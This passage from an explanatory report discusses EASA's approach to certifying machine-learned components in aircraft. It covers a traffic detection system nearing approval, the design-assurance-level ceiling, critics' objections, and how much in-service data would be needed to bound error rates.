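| Moving the network to the flight computer | Closed as a method | EASA requires applicants to validate each conversion and evaluate the final version |
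| Bounding rare catastrophic errors | Open | EASA does not yet accept learned components at level A or B |

Much of the progress has been agreement on what authorities should ask for. In 2020 a developer could not know what evidence about the data or the training an authority would want. By 2026 a list of that evidence existed, although for several items the developer and EASA would still have to negotiate what was sufficient.

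### Systems under application

The clearest evidence of a learned component near approval concerns a traffic detection system. According to a background note to *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, by the aviation information company CAPA, EASA's AI programme manager Guillaume Soudain said such a system could potentially be certified early in 2026. CAPA does not name the applicant. It is doubtful that the approval came on time, because EASA's September 2026 overview describes AI assistance for aircrew as something industry is already exploring and names no certified system.

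A traffic detector points out other aircraft to the pilots. If it misses one, the pilots can still look out for it themselves and use any other warnings the aircraft provides. If it reports one that is not there, they look and find nothing. They can also ignore the detector and continue the flight. A landing system that steers the aircraft has to be right continuously until touchdown, and pilots have only seconds to notice an error.

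CAPA also mentions several other AI certification projects at EASA, without describing them. The Boeing taxiing system in EASA's 2024 paper is more like ATTOL, because it detects the centreline and obstacles by camera and manages obstacle avoidance. EASA classifies it as level 2A. But it is a joint research project with EASA, and a taxiing aircraft can usually stop when its system's output is uncertain.

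### How far process evidence can go

The case for the new process is that it gives limited functions a realistic route to approval. The ceiling at level C excludes systems whose failure rates nobody can measure, but still allows displays, alerts and cross-checks. Refusing all learned components would also exclude some that might prevent accidents. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

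Critics can reply that a well-run process shows how carefully engineers worked but gives little indication of how often the network will be badly wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to ordinary software, and it is stronger for a network because reviewers cannot interpret its weights. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

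By setting its ceiling, EASA concedes much of the critics' argument for levels A and B, so the two views hardly conflict over a cross-check. They would conflict if a manufacturer asked EASA to lift the ceiling after some years of good service, and a cross-check could supply the evidence for that request. EASA expects applicants to record data in service and, in its example of Daedalean's system, suggests comparing the camera's output with ILS and GPS where available.

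If 1,000 aircraft each made two landings a day with the camera running, they would produce 730,000 comparisons a year. After a little over four years without a serious error, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in a million landings, the same order as EASA's limit for touchdown errors. Getting below one in a billion would take more than 4,000 years. The count would start again whenever engineers retrained the network.

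The comparisons with ILS would also be limited to airports that have it and to weather clear enough for the camera to see the runway. An airline that wanted to use the camera as sole guidance would want it mainly for airports without ILS, where the fleet would have collected almost no data.
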